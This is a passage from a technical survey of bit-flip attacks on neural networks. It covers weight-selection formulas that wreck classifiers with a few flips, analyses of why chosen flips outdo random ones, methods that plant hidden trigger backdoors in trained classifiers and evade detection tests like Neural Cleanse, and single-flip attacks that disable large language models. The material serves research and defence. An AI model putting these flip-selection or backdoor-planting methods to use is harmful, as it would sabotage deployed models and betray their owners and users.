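The basic attack of Galil and colleagues involves no search at all. It looks only at the first ten layers, sorts their weights by magnitude and flips the sign bits of the largest. They justify the size rule with an approximation that engineers have long used to decide which weights they can safely delete. At the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so a small change d in one weight raises the loss by about ½Hd², where H is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Flipping the sign of a weight θ changes it by −2θ, so

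rise in loss ≈ ½ · H · (2θ)² = 2Hθ²

If the curvature is similar across a layer, reversing the sign of the largest weight does the most harm. The formula supports this rule but doesn't prove it, because it is only accurate for small changes and reversing a layer's largest weight is a large one. It also applies only if the flip just reverses the sign, which is true of floating-point numbers but not of 8-bit integers, where the same flip brings a very large weight close to zero.

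The one-pass version adds a single run of the network, forwards and backwards, on one random input. It scores each weight as

|θ| + |gθ + ½g²θ²|

where g is the gradient of the sum of the network's outputs and g² stands in for the curvature. The loss of 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy from two sign flips came from this version, which removed 99.4% with the first flip alone. In the paper's full results, the weights-only version removed 6.6% of the accuracy with two flips and 51.9% with ten. A separate comparison in the same paper credits it with 99.7% after eight flips, where the full results give 40.8%. That comparison is hard to interpret for another reason too, because the paper describes the networks in it as 8-bit in one place and as full-precision in another.

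Ten flips removed more than 60% of the accuracy in over 40 of the 48 ImageNet classifiers with either version of the attack. The gradient used in the one-pass attack did not always help. In EfficientNetV2-S, the weights-only attack removed 90.7% of the accuracy and the one-pass attack removed 12.8%. ResNet-152 lost 32.4% with both. A small vision transformer lost 99.7% from one flip chosen by the size of the weight. Galil and colleagues found no clear link between a network's size and its vulnerability.

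The attack also works beyond ImageNet classification. On four other datasets (textures, aircraft, food and cars), five weights-only flips removed at least 85% of the accuracy of each network tested. One flip lowered the score of Mask R-CNN, which locates and labels objects in photographs, from 0.38 to 0.01 on a standard measure of box accuracy. YOLOv8-seg, a network for similar tasks, fell from 0.33 to 0.05.

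With ten flips, sign bits did more damage than top exponent bits in six of the eleven networks that Galil and colleagues compared. That is closer to an even split than their description of sign flips as usually more harmful in vision networks suggests. In ResNet-18, exponent flips did more damage, removing 99.9% of the accuracy compared with 70.6% for sign flips.

### Which layers to attack

An attacker who chooses weights by size alone can pick the wrong ones. In ShuffleNetV2, the largest weights are in the later layers, where flips have little effect on accuracy. The table gives the percentage of accuracy that Galil and colleagues removed when they limited the attack to certain layers.

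| Layers open to attack | 1 flip | 2 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| First 100 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| First 10 | 93.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| First 2 | 93.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| First only | 59.5 | 53.7 | 88.5 |
| Last 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Rakin and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Twenty flips confined to the first layer cut accuracy to 10.06%, while twenty in the last layer left it at 84.61%. When the search could flip bits in any layer, nine of its 15 flips fell in the first six layers. In ResNets, however, which have connections that carry values past some layers, the search tended to spread its flips evenly.

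In the "First only" row, two flips did less damage than one. Flips can cancel when they hit the same filter, one of the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image to detect a pattern such as an edge. A filter's output is the sum of its weights times the pixel values beneath them. Reversing the signs of weights wᵢ and wⱼ changes that output by

−2(wᵢxᵢ + wⱼxⱼ)

An edge filter has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so their contributions to the output largely cancel. Suppose the weights are 2 and −2, and the two pixel values each average zero, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Reversing the sign of one weight changes the output by a mean square of 16, while reversing both changes it by only 3.2. With both signs reversed, the filter is nearly the negative of the original and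 still detects the edge.

Galil and colleagues saw this happen in MobileNetV3-Large. Two flips removed 81.3% of its accuracy, and a third in the same filter reduced the accuracy loss to 47.0%. Placing the third flip in a different filter raised the loss to 94.0%. Their attack therefore allows only one flip per filter in convolutional networks.

### Attacking without the weights

All these methods produce a list of exact bits to flip. The attacker may be unable to flip some of them in memory, and further training can change the weights used to choose them. Abumandour and colleagues avoid such lists by flipping random bits in a quantised network's few high-precision numbers, such as its biases. The attacker needs to know the network's layers and the sizes and formats of its stored numbers, but not their values.

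In simulations where every chosen bit could flip, this reduced six image classifiers to chance accuracy within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs. The median successful run took 4 flips for ResNet-18 and 14 for ResNet-50, the most resistant of the six. On four of the classifiers, progressive search took 6 to 19 flips, while random flips took a median of 2 to 4. Random selection can need fewer flips because progressive search tests only the quantised weights, not the biases.

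Abumandour and colleagues also attacked the classifiers while the owner continued to train them, flipping at most four bits in each of 50 passes through the training data. Training changed up to 40.1% of the 8-bit weights, which would have made a list of exact bits to flip outdated. The random flips still reduced four of the six networks to chance accuracy in every run. The other two, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, fell from more than 94% to mean accuracies of 16.4% and 24.6%.

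## Why a few chosen flips outweigh many random ones

Random flips do less harm than chosen ones partly because they usually miss the bits that matter, and partly because their effects tend to cancel out.

### The chance of hitting a critical bit

Call a bit critical if flipping it alone ruins the network. If m of a network's N bits are critical, one random flip misses them all with probability 1 − m/N, so k random flips hit at least one with probability

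1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

ResNet-18 has about 93 million weight bits. If 1,000 of them were critical, 100 random flips would hit at least one about 0.1% of the time, and it would take about 64,000 random flips to have a 50% chance of hitting one. If 93,000 were critical, 100 random flips would hit at least one about 10% of the time. An attacker who knows the positions needs only one flip in either case.

The same formula can roughly estimate the number of critical bits from the share of random trials that fail. In the *Rotated Robustness* tests of the language model OPT-125M, each bit flipped with probability 0.0003, and 5.2% of the trials ended in catastrophic failure. If one critical flip was enough to cause a failure, the model had about 180 critical bits among roughly 670 million.

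Abumandour and colleagues also tested random flips as a baseline, up to 32 per run in image and speech classifiers and 64 in language models. On most networks, median accuracy barely changed. The main exception was DS-CNN, a small network that recognises spoken commands, which fell to chance accuracy in 33.4% of runs. It keeps 9.7% of its bits in 32-bit integers, a larger share than in the other classifiers. By the formula, a failure rate of 33.4% means about 1.3% of its bits are critical, well below 9.7%, as one would expect if flipping the low bits of a 32-bit integer has little effect.

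The four language models fell to guessing level in at most 12.5% of runs. Their high-precision tensors (arrays of numbers stored in a wider format) hold less than 0.04% of the bits, so 64 random flips would hit one of those bits at most 2.5% of the time. Models that failed more often than that must have some damaging bits elsewhere, perhaps in the scale factors that blocks of 8-bit weights share.

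The rarity of damaging bits does little to protect a 32-bit network. Hong and colleagues estimate that 100 random flips would probably damage VGG16 seriously.

The rarity of critical bits also doesn't explain attacks in which no single flip is critical. In a comparison by Galil and colleagues, progressive bit search removed 5.5% of ResNet-50's accuracy with its first flip and 99.7% with five flips.

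### Effects that cancel and effects that add

For small changes, the loss changes by roughly

ΔL ≈ g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + … + gₖaₖ

where aᵢ is the amount by which a flip moves a weight and gᵢ is the gradient for that weight. In this approximation a random flip is about as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so random effects partly cancel. If the effects are independent and each has a standard deviation of s, the total of k random effects is typically about √k times s. An attacker picks only flips that raise the loss, starting with the largest effects, so the total grows with every flip.

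The table shows the totals if the effects follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero.

| Flips | Total effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| 13 random | about 3.6s, up or down |
| 13 random, all of them harmful | about 10s |
| Best 13 of a million | about 57s |
| Best 13 of 93 million | about 69s |
| 100 random | about 10s, up or down |
| 100,000 random | about 316s, up or down |

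An attacker who chooses flips whose effects don't cancel raises the total effect from 3.6s to 10s. Also choosing the flips with the largest effects raises it to 57s, so this second step accounts for most of the advantage. A larger network adds little, because the Gaussian curve falls so steeply that even the largest of 93 million effects is less than 6s.

*Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) derives a more general result that does not assume a bell curve. It compares a random change to k weights with the worst change of the same size ε (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). When ε is small, the worst change raises the loss by about εG, where G is the length of the gradient vector. A random change typically has only 1/√k of that effect. For the 11.7 million weights of ResNet-18, this is about 0.03%, so a random change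 would have to be more than 3,000 times as large to match the worst one. The first-order effects cancel when averaged over all directions, leaving a much smaller term that depends on the curvature of the loss.

Experiments on trained networks support this. *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2024) compared random and gradient-directed changes to the weights of image classifiers, and found that random changes had to be considerably larger to disturb the network as much. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for the most harmful direction to move a language model's weights, keeping the total change the same size as random noise. Most directions were safe, but a short move in the worst one quickly degraded every ability tested.

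These experiments changed weights throughout the network, which an attacker with 13 flips cannot do. Zhang and colleagues also analysed attacks limited to n weights and found that, to first order, the best one changes the n weights with the largest gradients. If all the gradients were equally large, changing 13 of 11.7 million weights would have only √(13/11,700,000), or about 0.1%, of the effect of the worst change of the same total size across all the weights. The large number of weights therefore explains why random changes do so little, but not why 13 flips are enough. Such a small number of flips can be enough only if the individual changes are very large or the gradient is concentrated in a few weights.

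### Where the simple model fails

In the Gaussian model, 100,000 random flips have a typical effect of 316s, more than five times that of the best 13 flips out of a million. The measurements don't fit this. Thirteen chosen flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to the level of random guessing, while 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently lower accuracy in many of the 48 classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, although 16 of the 48 lost at least half their accuracy. The comparison is rough, because the chosen flips were in 8-bit integers and the random ones were in floating-point weights, mostly in other networks.

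Stutz and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they tested random and chosen flips on the same design of CIFAR-10 network, with 44 million weight bits. They probably used two separately trained copies, since the error without flips was 4.32% in the random tests and 4.89% in the chosen-flip tests. The random results are averages, while the chosen-flip results are the worst of several attempts.

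| Flips | Test error |
|---|---|
| 44,000 random | 5.54% |
| 440,000 random | 32.05% |
| 660,000 random | 68.65% |
| 160 chosen by progressive bit search | 34.42% |
| 160 chosen by the attack of Stutz and colleagues | 91.18% |

The 160 flips from progressive search did about as much harm as 440,000 random ones. The Gaussian model gives a similar figure. It predicts that the 160 most harmful of 44 million flips have a total effect of about 750s, which is the typical effect of about 560,000 random flips. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the model's assumptions are poor. The effects of flips in 8-bit weights can't follow a single bell curve, since flipping the top bit changes a weight 128 times as much as flipping the lowest. The model also implies that random flips improve the network half the time, but their average effect in these tests was clearly harmful.

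The second attack did far more damage with the same number of flips, so the progressive search result understates the damage 160 flips can do. Stutz and colleagues found that the easiest way to ruin a classifier is to make it give the same answer to every image, which is the aim of their class-directed attack. With 320 flips, that attack raised the error to 91.18%, while the version with no chosen label reached 8.54% when it could flip bits in any layer. Limiting the attack to the final layer also gave 91.18%. Following the gradient is therefore not enough to find the worst flips.

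The number of flips needed also depends on the network's design. Stutz and colleagues compared two versions of the CIFAR-10 network, both trained with tight limits on weight size. Progressive search with 160 flips raised the error to 89.48% in the version with batch normalisation, but to only 14.84% in the version with group normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image. The networks in the table above used group normalisation, while most of the ResNets that fail after about a dozen flips use batch normalisation. This difference may explain some of the gap between 13 flips and 160.

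### Concentrated influence

The Gaussian model may underestimate the damage from a dozen chosen flips because a few weights have effects far larger than a bell curve allows. Galil and colleagues provide fairly direct evidence that such weights exist. They repeated the test of 100,000 random sign flips on the 16 badly damaged classifiers while protecting some of the weights. Protecting a small share of the weights, starting with the largest, prevented much of the damage, while protecting a random 20% hardly helped. Most of the harm from the 100,000 flips therefore came from the few that hit large weights. In a floating-point network, a sign flip also changes a large weight more than a small one, so the test does not separate the importance of the weight from the size of the change.

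However, large weights are not always the most influential. In ShuffleNetV2, smaller weights in early layers matter far more. Rakin and colleagues suggest that an error introduced early grows as it passes through later layers. They borrow this idea from a theory of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) and warn that it may not hold for some designs, such as ResNets.

In quantised networks, influence is also concentrated in the high-precision numbers. Abumandour and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in six classifiers and measured the squared change in the outputs. The change was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a typical bias tensor as for a typical tensor of 8-bit weights. In ResNet-18, the median share of intermediate values that changed by more than 10% was 54% for flips in high-precision numbers and 1% for flips in 8-bit weights.

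In the 8-bit weights themselves, how far an error spreads is a less reliable guide to the damage it does. A few flips there do serious harm, but they don't consistently disturb more intermediate values than other flips do. Abumandour and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to search for the harmful ones.

### Flips that make later flips worse

A few flips can also do more damage than the model predicts if early flips increase the harm done by later ones. The ResNet-50 results appear to fit this pattern. If each of the five flips had removed as much accuracy as the first, the total drop would have been about 28%, not 99.7%. But accuracy is a poor test of whether effects add up, because a steady rise in the loss function can leave most answers unchanged for a while and then change many of them at once.

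The four-weight network in the previous section's worked example is a clearer case. Changing w₁ from 3 to 7 at the start would have raised its score by 16, helping the network. After the flip in w₃ turned a multiplier of 4 into −4, the same change to w₁ lowered the score by 16. Adding up the separate effects of the two flips would therefore give the wrong sign for the second one.

Random flips also interact, but because no attacker chooses them, they are as likely to weaken each other as to reinforce each other. Progressive search exploits interactions by recalculating the gradients after every flip. No published measurement separates the effect of interactions from that of concentrated influence. An experiment could do so by flipping each bit in a successful set on its own, adding up the rises in loss, and comparing the total with the rise from flipping all the bits together.

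### Are chosen flips just bigger flips?

Chosen flips usually change a weight by more than random flips do. *DeepNcode* (2024) examined 3,700 simulated attacks on 8-bit networks, using three methods. The most significant bit changed in 80.4% of the 158,310 altered weights, while a random flip hits that bit one time in eight. Flipping that bit moves a weight by 128 steps, while a random flip moves it by about 32 on average. Some of the advantage of chosen flips could therefore come from making bigger changes.

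A fair control would flip as many bits as the attack, chosen at random from the same bit position and the same layers. In a floating-point network, it should also match the sizes of the attacked weights. An 8-bit network doesn't need this match, because every sign-bit flip in a layer changes its weight by the same amount.

The original ResNet-18 experiment unintentionally comes close to such a control. One hundred random flips include about 12 or 13 sign flips on average, almost as many as the attack used. All one hundred together lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, so the choice of bit position explains very little of the attack's damage in that network.

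The experiment does not rule out that a flip's layer affects how much harm it does. ResNet-18's first layer holds only 9,408 of its 11.7 million weights, so the chance that at least one of the 12 or 13 random sign flips would land there is only about 1%. If almost any sign flip in a small early layer did severe harm, random flips across the whole network would rarely reveal it.

Galil and colleagues ran a more closely matched test on three language models, with the random sign flips in the same five transformer blocks as the chosen ones. The table gives the percentage of 50 mathematics questions that the models answered correctly.

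| Model | No flips | Random sign flips | Sign flips in the largest weights | Sign flips chosen with one gradient pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94 | 92 (100 flips) | 0 (32 flips) | 0 (17 flips) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86 | 80 (100 flips) | 84 (30 flips) | 4 (28 flips) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78 | 70 (27 flips) | 0 (2 flips) | 0 (4 flips) |

The three attacks used the same bit position and the same choice of blocks, so neither can explain these differences. The attacks did target weights of different sizes. Size could explain much of the difference for Nemotron Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B, since flipping bits in the largest weights was enough to reduce both models' scores to zero.

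In Qwen3-4B, which weights the attacker changed mattered far more than the total size of the change. Reversing the signs of the 30 largest weights makes the biggest total change that 30 sign flips in those blocks can produce, yet the model lost only one correct answer. The 28 flips chosen with the help of a gradient did not change the weights by more in total, but they left the model with two correct answers out of 50. In ResNet-50, too, two flips chosen with a gradient did far more damage than two flips in the largest weights of the same layers.

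The score used in these one-pass attacks ignores whether a flip would raise or lower the loss. Its success therefore shows that finding sensitive weights helps, but not that choosing flips that all change the loss in the same direction does. Progressive search does both, and no experiment has measured their contributions separately.

The evidence from 8-bit networks is less clear. B3FA, an attack that Abumandour and colleagues used for comparison, flips the sign bits of large weights without using gradients. With up to 32 flips, only the smallest ResNet fell to chance accuracy, and in at most 2% of runs. These runs simulated memory in which only a few cells can flip, so the attack could not flip every bit it targeted. Under the same limits, the gradient-based attack DeepHammer also failed on every network when flippable cells were rarest. B3FA's weak results may therefore not be due to its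 lack of gradients.

None of these studies ran the full control on an 8-bit network, though it would take little effort. After an attack on ResNet-18, a researcher could restore the weights, flip the same number of randomly chosen sign bits in each attacked layer, and repeat this many times. If accuracy stayed high, the choice of individual weights would explain the attack's damage. A collapse would instead mean that those layers are vulnerable as a whole, and an attacker would hardly need to search within them.

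## Flips that plant a hidden backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary photographs as well as it did before, but when a photograph contains the trigger, such as a coloured patch in one corner, it assigns the photograph to a class the attacker chose. Attackers usually plant backdoors by tampering with the training data, but bit flips can plant one after the network has been trained without any tampering.

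Destructive attacks look for flips that raise the loss. An attacker planting a backdoor looks for the stored bits B′ that minimise

L(f(x; B′), t) + λ · L(f(x̂; B′), t̂), subject to D(B′, B) ≤ N

Here x is a batch of ordinary images with correct labels t, x̂ is the same batch with the trigger added, t̂ is the attacker's class, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. D and N are again the Hamming distance and the flip budget. The loss on ordinary images rises when the network misclassifies them, which steers the search away from flips that reduce accuracy on those images. The loss on triggered images falls as the network assigns more of them to the attacker's class.

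The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the attacker's class. It means little without the accuracy on ordinary images, because a ruined network that assigns every image to that class scores 100%. An accurate network that ignores the trigger scores about 10% on CIFAR-10, since a tenth of the images belong to the attacker's class.

### From hundreds of flips to a dozen

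Rakin, He and Fan (2019) introduced the first attack of this kind, the Targeted Bit Trojan, in *TBT*. It works on the last layer of an 8-bit classifier, which turns a list of features into one score per class. The attack picks the features with the most influence on the target class and designs a small square patch that drives them to high values. It then adjusts the weights between those features and the target class by gradient descent on the two losses. It counts the changed bits afterwards and does not try to keep their number low.

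*ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) determines the number of flips during the search. The attack chooses which layer to target and changes one weight at a time, measuring the success rate after each change. It stops when the rate reaches a target or the budget runs out. The table compares ProFlip with the Targeted Bit Trojan on 8-bit networks. The Targeted Bit Trojan's flip counts on ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, come from Chen and colleagues.

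| Attack | Network and data | Flips | Attack success rate (%) | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Bit Trojan | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84 | 91.9 | 91.9 → 82.3 |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 413 | 93.2 | 91.9 → 89.1 |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 568 | 99.9 | 69.0 → 69.1 |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | VGG-16, SVHN | 565 | 73.8 | 99.6 → 73.9 |
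| ProFlip | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.9 | 93.1 → 90.3 |
| ProFlip | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 15 | 94.3 | 69.0 → 67.6 |
| ProFlip | VGG-16, SVHN | 20 | 94.5 | 98.6 → 95.3 |

The 84 flips reported in the *TBT* abstract lowered the network's accuracy by almost ten points, which an owner might well notice. Keeping the loss below three points required 413 flips. On SVHN the attack largely failed, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its being restricted to the last layer. ProFlip instead selected the biases of an earlier layer in that network.

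Class 6 of CIFAR-10 was the hardest target for the Targeted Bit Trojan but the easiest for ProFlip, which suggests that the difficulty depended more on the method than on the class. The Targeted Bit Trojan had a success rate of 80.8% on class 6. Rakin and colleagues suspected that the patch was in the wrong place for that class, and moving it from the bottom right corner to the top left raised the rate to 96.4%. ProFlip's patch was also at the bottom right, yet the attack needed just four flips in a single weight. The comparison is loose because the networks were trained separately.

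ProFlip's low flip counts also depend a good deal on the trigger. Before any bit flips, Chen and colleagues' patches already had a success rate of 51% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 85% for VGG-16. The patches were already attacks on the input, and the flips only made them more successful. The attack on ResNet-18 needed three flips when the patch was enlarged from 9.8% to 11.8% of the image and 42 when it was shrunk to 6.25%, so a backdoor's flip count is hard to interpret without knowing the size and strength of its trigger.

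### Redirecting one class without a trigger

An attacker who cannot alter the inputs can still aim for a specific mistake. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) uses progressive bit search to lower a loss instead of raising it. The attack can make the network assign every image to one class, assign images of one class to another regardless of the effect on the rest, or assign images of one class to another while keeping the rest correct. The third version uses a two-part loss like the one for backdoors, with images of the class to be misclassified in place of the triggered ones.

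The ImageNet test tried to make an 8-bit ResNet-18 label hens as geese. The network's accuracy before the attack was 69.2%.

| Aim | Mean flips | Attack success rate (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image becomes a goose | 32.6 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Hens become geese, other classes ignored | 16.7 | 100 | 32.1 |
| Hens become geese, other classes protected | 27.3 | 100 | 59.5 |

Protecting the other classes took about 11 more flips and saved 27 points of accuracy. The paper calls this version stealthy, but the network still lost about one in seven of its correct answers. The 100% figure was measured on only 25 hen photographs in each of three runs, and the number of flips varied widely between runs. Under the same attack, the accuracy of MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, fell from 72.0% to 34.0%.

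On CIFAR-10, the protected version left ResNet-20 with an accuracy anywhere from 31% to 88%, depending on which class it redirected and to which other class. A trigger probably makes the attacker's task easier, because the attacker can design triggered images to look unlike anything the network normally receives. Without a trigger, the flips have to separate hens from other birds even though they share features.

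T-BFA's results partly match the finding of Stutz and colleagues that the easiest way to ruin a classifier is to make it give the same answer to every input. On ResNet-20, sending every image to one class took 4 flips, while progressive search with no chosen class took 28. On ImageNet, however, the one-class attack on ResNet-18 needed 32.6 flips on average, compared with a median of 13 for the original search. The counts are not fully comparable, because the one-class attack stops only when nearly every image lands in the chosen class, which is a stricter goal than destroying accuracy.

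### Why one flip can be enough

Each class score in the last layer is a weighted sum of features, so enlarging a single weight makes one class's score depend more strongly on one feature. If ordinary images rarely produce much of that feature, the change hardly affects their scores. But an attacker who can design an input with a very large value of the feature gets a very large score for that class.

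Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, built their attack on this idea. They pick the weight first and then fit the trigger to it, whereas in earlier attacks the trigger was chosen first and the bits were selected to suit it.

In the 32-bit networks attacked, flipping the top exponent bit of a weight would wreck the network for all inputs, so the attack flips a lower exponent bit, which can double a weight of 0.75 to 1.5. A weight below 1 stays below 2 after any such flip, so the increase is modest and the attack relies on the trigger for the rest of the effect.

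An invented example shows how the two combine. Suppose that, for a photograph of a dog, all features but one add up to 6 for "dog" and 2 for "cat". The remaining feature has a weight of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.75 for "cat". Its value is 0.1 in the ordinary photograph and 10 when the trigger is present. The trigger doesn't change the other features.

| Photograph | Weight for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Score for "cat" | Answer |
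|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 6.06 | 2.08 | dog |
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 6.06 | 2.15 | dog |
| With trigger | 0.75 | 12 | 9.5 | dog |
| With trigger | 1.5 | 12 | 17 | cat |

Such a change can work in a real network. Li and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, set its last-layer weights one at a time to values between 1 and 40, and raised the corresponding feature to 2 to imitate a trigger. Many weights gave a high attack success rate with little loss of accuracy at values up to 30, but far fewer did at 40.

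The full attack gave these results, averaged over all target classes. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Network and data | Accuracy before (%) | Points lost | Success, trigger only (%) | Success, flip only (%) | Success, both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.45 | 0.01 | 14.26 | 10.24 | 99.96 |
| VGG-16, GTSRB | 90.85 | 0.16 | 4.57 | 3.27 | 99.35 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.96 | 0.05 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 99.93 |
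| ViT-B-16, ImageNet | 81.07 | 0.003 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 99.33 |

With the flip alone, the attack succeeds about as often as guessing would, and with the trigger alone it does little better. But Li and colleagues designed the trigger to excite one feature, not to fool an unaltered network, so testing it alone understates what an attacker could do without a flip. As a fairer baseline, they tested a single disturbance designed to push any image towards the target class in an unaltered network. It succeeded on 29% to 56% of images, so the flip still makes a large difference.

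The success rates are near-perfect partly because Li and colleagues kept only the pairs of weight and trigger that worked on all 1,024 of the attacker's sample images and lowered accuracy on those images by at most 0.1 points. A real attacker could select pairs in the same way, so this does not weaken the result, but the result does not imply that every weight would work if enlarged.

The attack also works on networks stored in eight bits. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) reports an average success rate of 98.9% from one flip in quantised classifiers, with an average accuracy loss of 0.0%. The attack in *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) also needed about one flip, but the attacker helped train the network and prepared it for that flip. The flip then changed the network's answer for one particular input.

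*Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon* (Wang et al., 2025) attacks quantised vision transformers through their scale factors, the stored step sizes that many weights share. Its success rate exceeded 90% on all five designs with 50 flips. *Tossing in the Dark* (Wang, Tang and colleagues) addresses attackers who have only partial knowledge of the network.

### Why random errors do not plant backdoors

Many sets of flips lower a network's accuracy, but very few add one specific response without changing the network's other behavior. For the one-flip attack, Li and colleagues counted 789 of the 5,120 weights in the last layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that flipping a lower exponent bit would raise to between 1 and 2. The whole network has roughly 11 million 32-bit weights, so as a rough estimate, about one random flip in 450,000 hits one of those 789 bits.

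It would take about 300,000 random flips to have an even chance of enlarging a suitable weight. More than 9,000 of those flips would land on top exponent bits, and in most of the classifiers that Hong and colleagues tested, nearly half of flips to those bits do serious damage. Random errors would therefore almost certainly destroy the network long before they enlarged a suitable weight.

A random bit error that happened to enlarge the right weight would still not create a working backdoor. In the flip-only results above, a weight was enlarged without a matching trigger, and the target class gained almost nothing. At most, an accidental flip leaves a weakness that an attacker could later exploit by reading the altered weights and designing an input for them.

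This argument is based on counting because none of these papers measured how often random flips produce a backdoor. Chen and colleagues write that random flips give a very low attack success rate, but they cite the original bit-flip study, which tested how much random flips reduce accuracy.

The usual measurements of random-error tolerance would also miss a backdoor. Robust test error counts mistakes on ordinary images, so by that measure the flip in ResNet-18 is almost harmless, even though it gives an attacker control over the network's answers to triggered images.

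### Passing an accuracy check

A loss of 0.01 points on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is one extra mistake. If the owner checked the network on 1,000 new images, accuracy would vary by about one point through chance alone, so no practical accuracy test would find the change. The earlier backdoors are easier to notice. ProFlip's loss of 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 is 280 extra mistakes.

Some tests, such as Neural Cleanse, look for backdoors directly. Neural Cleanse computes the smallest pattern that would push images into each class and flags a class whose pattern is unusually small. Both *TBT* and *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* describe their attacks as practically immune to such tests, mainly because owners run them before deployment and the flip comes later. That argument fails if the owner repeats the test after the flip. The supplement to *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit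 Flip* offers more direct evidence. After one flip in a quantised network, the pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered for the attacker's class looked like those for the other classes.

Further training weakens the one-flip attack more than the paper's summary suggests. Li and colleagues trained each network for up to five more passes through its data, then let the attacker try several exponent bits in each weight chosen before that training. The average success rate fell to about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. The best combination of weight and trigger still reached about 99% on every dataset, and they present this as a continuing threat. But an attacker who could not read the new weights would not know which combination to use, and most attempts would fail.

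Li and colleagues judge the practical risk to be low, because the attacker needs a copy of the network and a program running on the same physical machine. In real memory, unintended extra flips can also spoil a backdoor, a problem that *ROBBIN* (2026) addresses.

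## Bit flips in large language models

A few bit flips can disable a large language model, even though it has far more weights than the image classifiers in most bit-flip research. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, while even a fairly small language model today has several billion. In *AttentionBreaker*, Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) attacked an 8-bit version of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Three flips among its roughly 64 billion weight bits lowered its score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 67.3% to 0%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the 0% suggests that the damaged model no longer gave valid answers. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 12.6 to about 472,000.

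Random flips in 8-bit weights usually do much less damage. In the *Rotated Robustness* tests, the perplexity of a far smaller model stayed close to normal in most trials after about 200,000 random flips.

### A single flip

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, reduced the number of flips to one. Their attack considers only flips that keep a weight between the smallest and largest weights in its layer. This rules out the enormous values that top exponent flips produce, which can crash the program and which a simple range check would catch. The attack scores each weight as

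score = |∂L/∂w| × (largest change that one allowed flip can make to w)

If a float16 weight is 0.5 in a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, flipping its top exponent bit would give 32,768, which the rule forbids. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit gives about 0.5005, and flipping the sign bit gives −0.5. The sign flip makes the largest allowed change, which is 1, so the score equals the size of the gradient.

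The attack avoids scoring every weight. No allowed flip can move a weight by more than the width of its layer's range, so a weight's score cannot exceed its gradient times that width. The search goes through each layer's weights from the largest gradient down and moves to the next layer once this limit falls below the hundredth-best score so far. For Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba with 14.8 billion weights, this left 15,569 scores to compute. The attack then tries each of the 100 best candidates on 100 test questions and keeps the most harmful one. The whole search took about 18 minutes on one graphics card.

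The table gives the MMLU results in per cent. A critical flip is one that took accuracy below 25% on its own.

| Model | bfloat16: before → after one flip | Critical flips found | 8-bit weights: before → after | Flips in 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 → 0 | 53 | 48 → 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69 → 0 | 15 | 71 → 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 → 0 | 8 | 63 → 0 | 1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68 → 0 | 52 | 69 → 0 | 1 |
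| Qwen3-8B | 70 → 0 | 38 | 67 → 5 | 1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 72 → 0 | 22 | 64 → 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77 → 0 | 40 | 79 → 8 | 1 |

These are the best of three runs. Storing the weights in 8 bits gave some protection, since the search found only two critical flips in each of six models and none in Gemma3-12B. But the 8-bit models kept small parts, such as biases and normalisation values, in 16-bit floating point. When the attack could reach those too, one flip was enough for every model on both MMLU and SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Abumandour and colleagues found the same weakness in image classifiers.

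The larger Qwen3 models were no safer than the smaller ones. Critical bits make up a smaller share of a larger model, so a single random flip is less likely to hit one. But at a fixed bit error rate, a larger model also has more flips, so the expected number of hits stays the same unless the number of critical bits changes.

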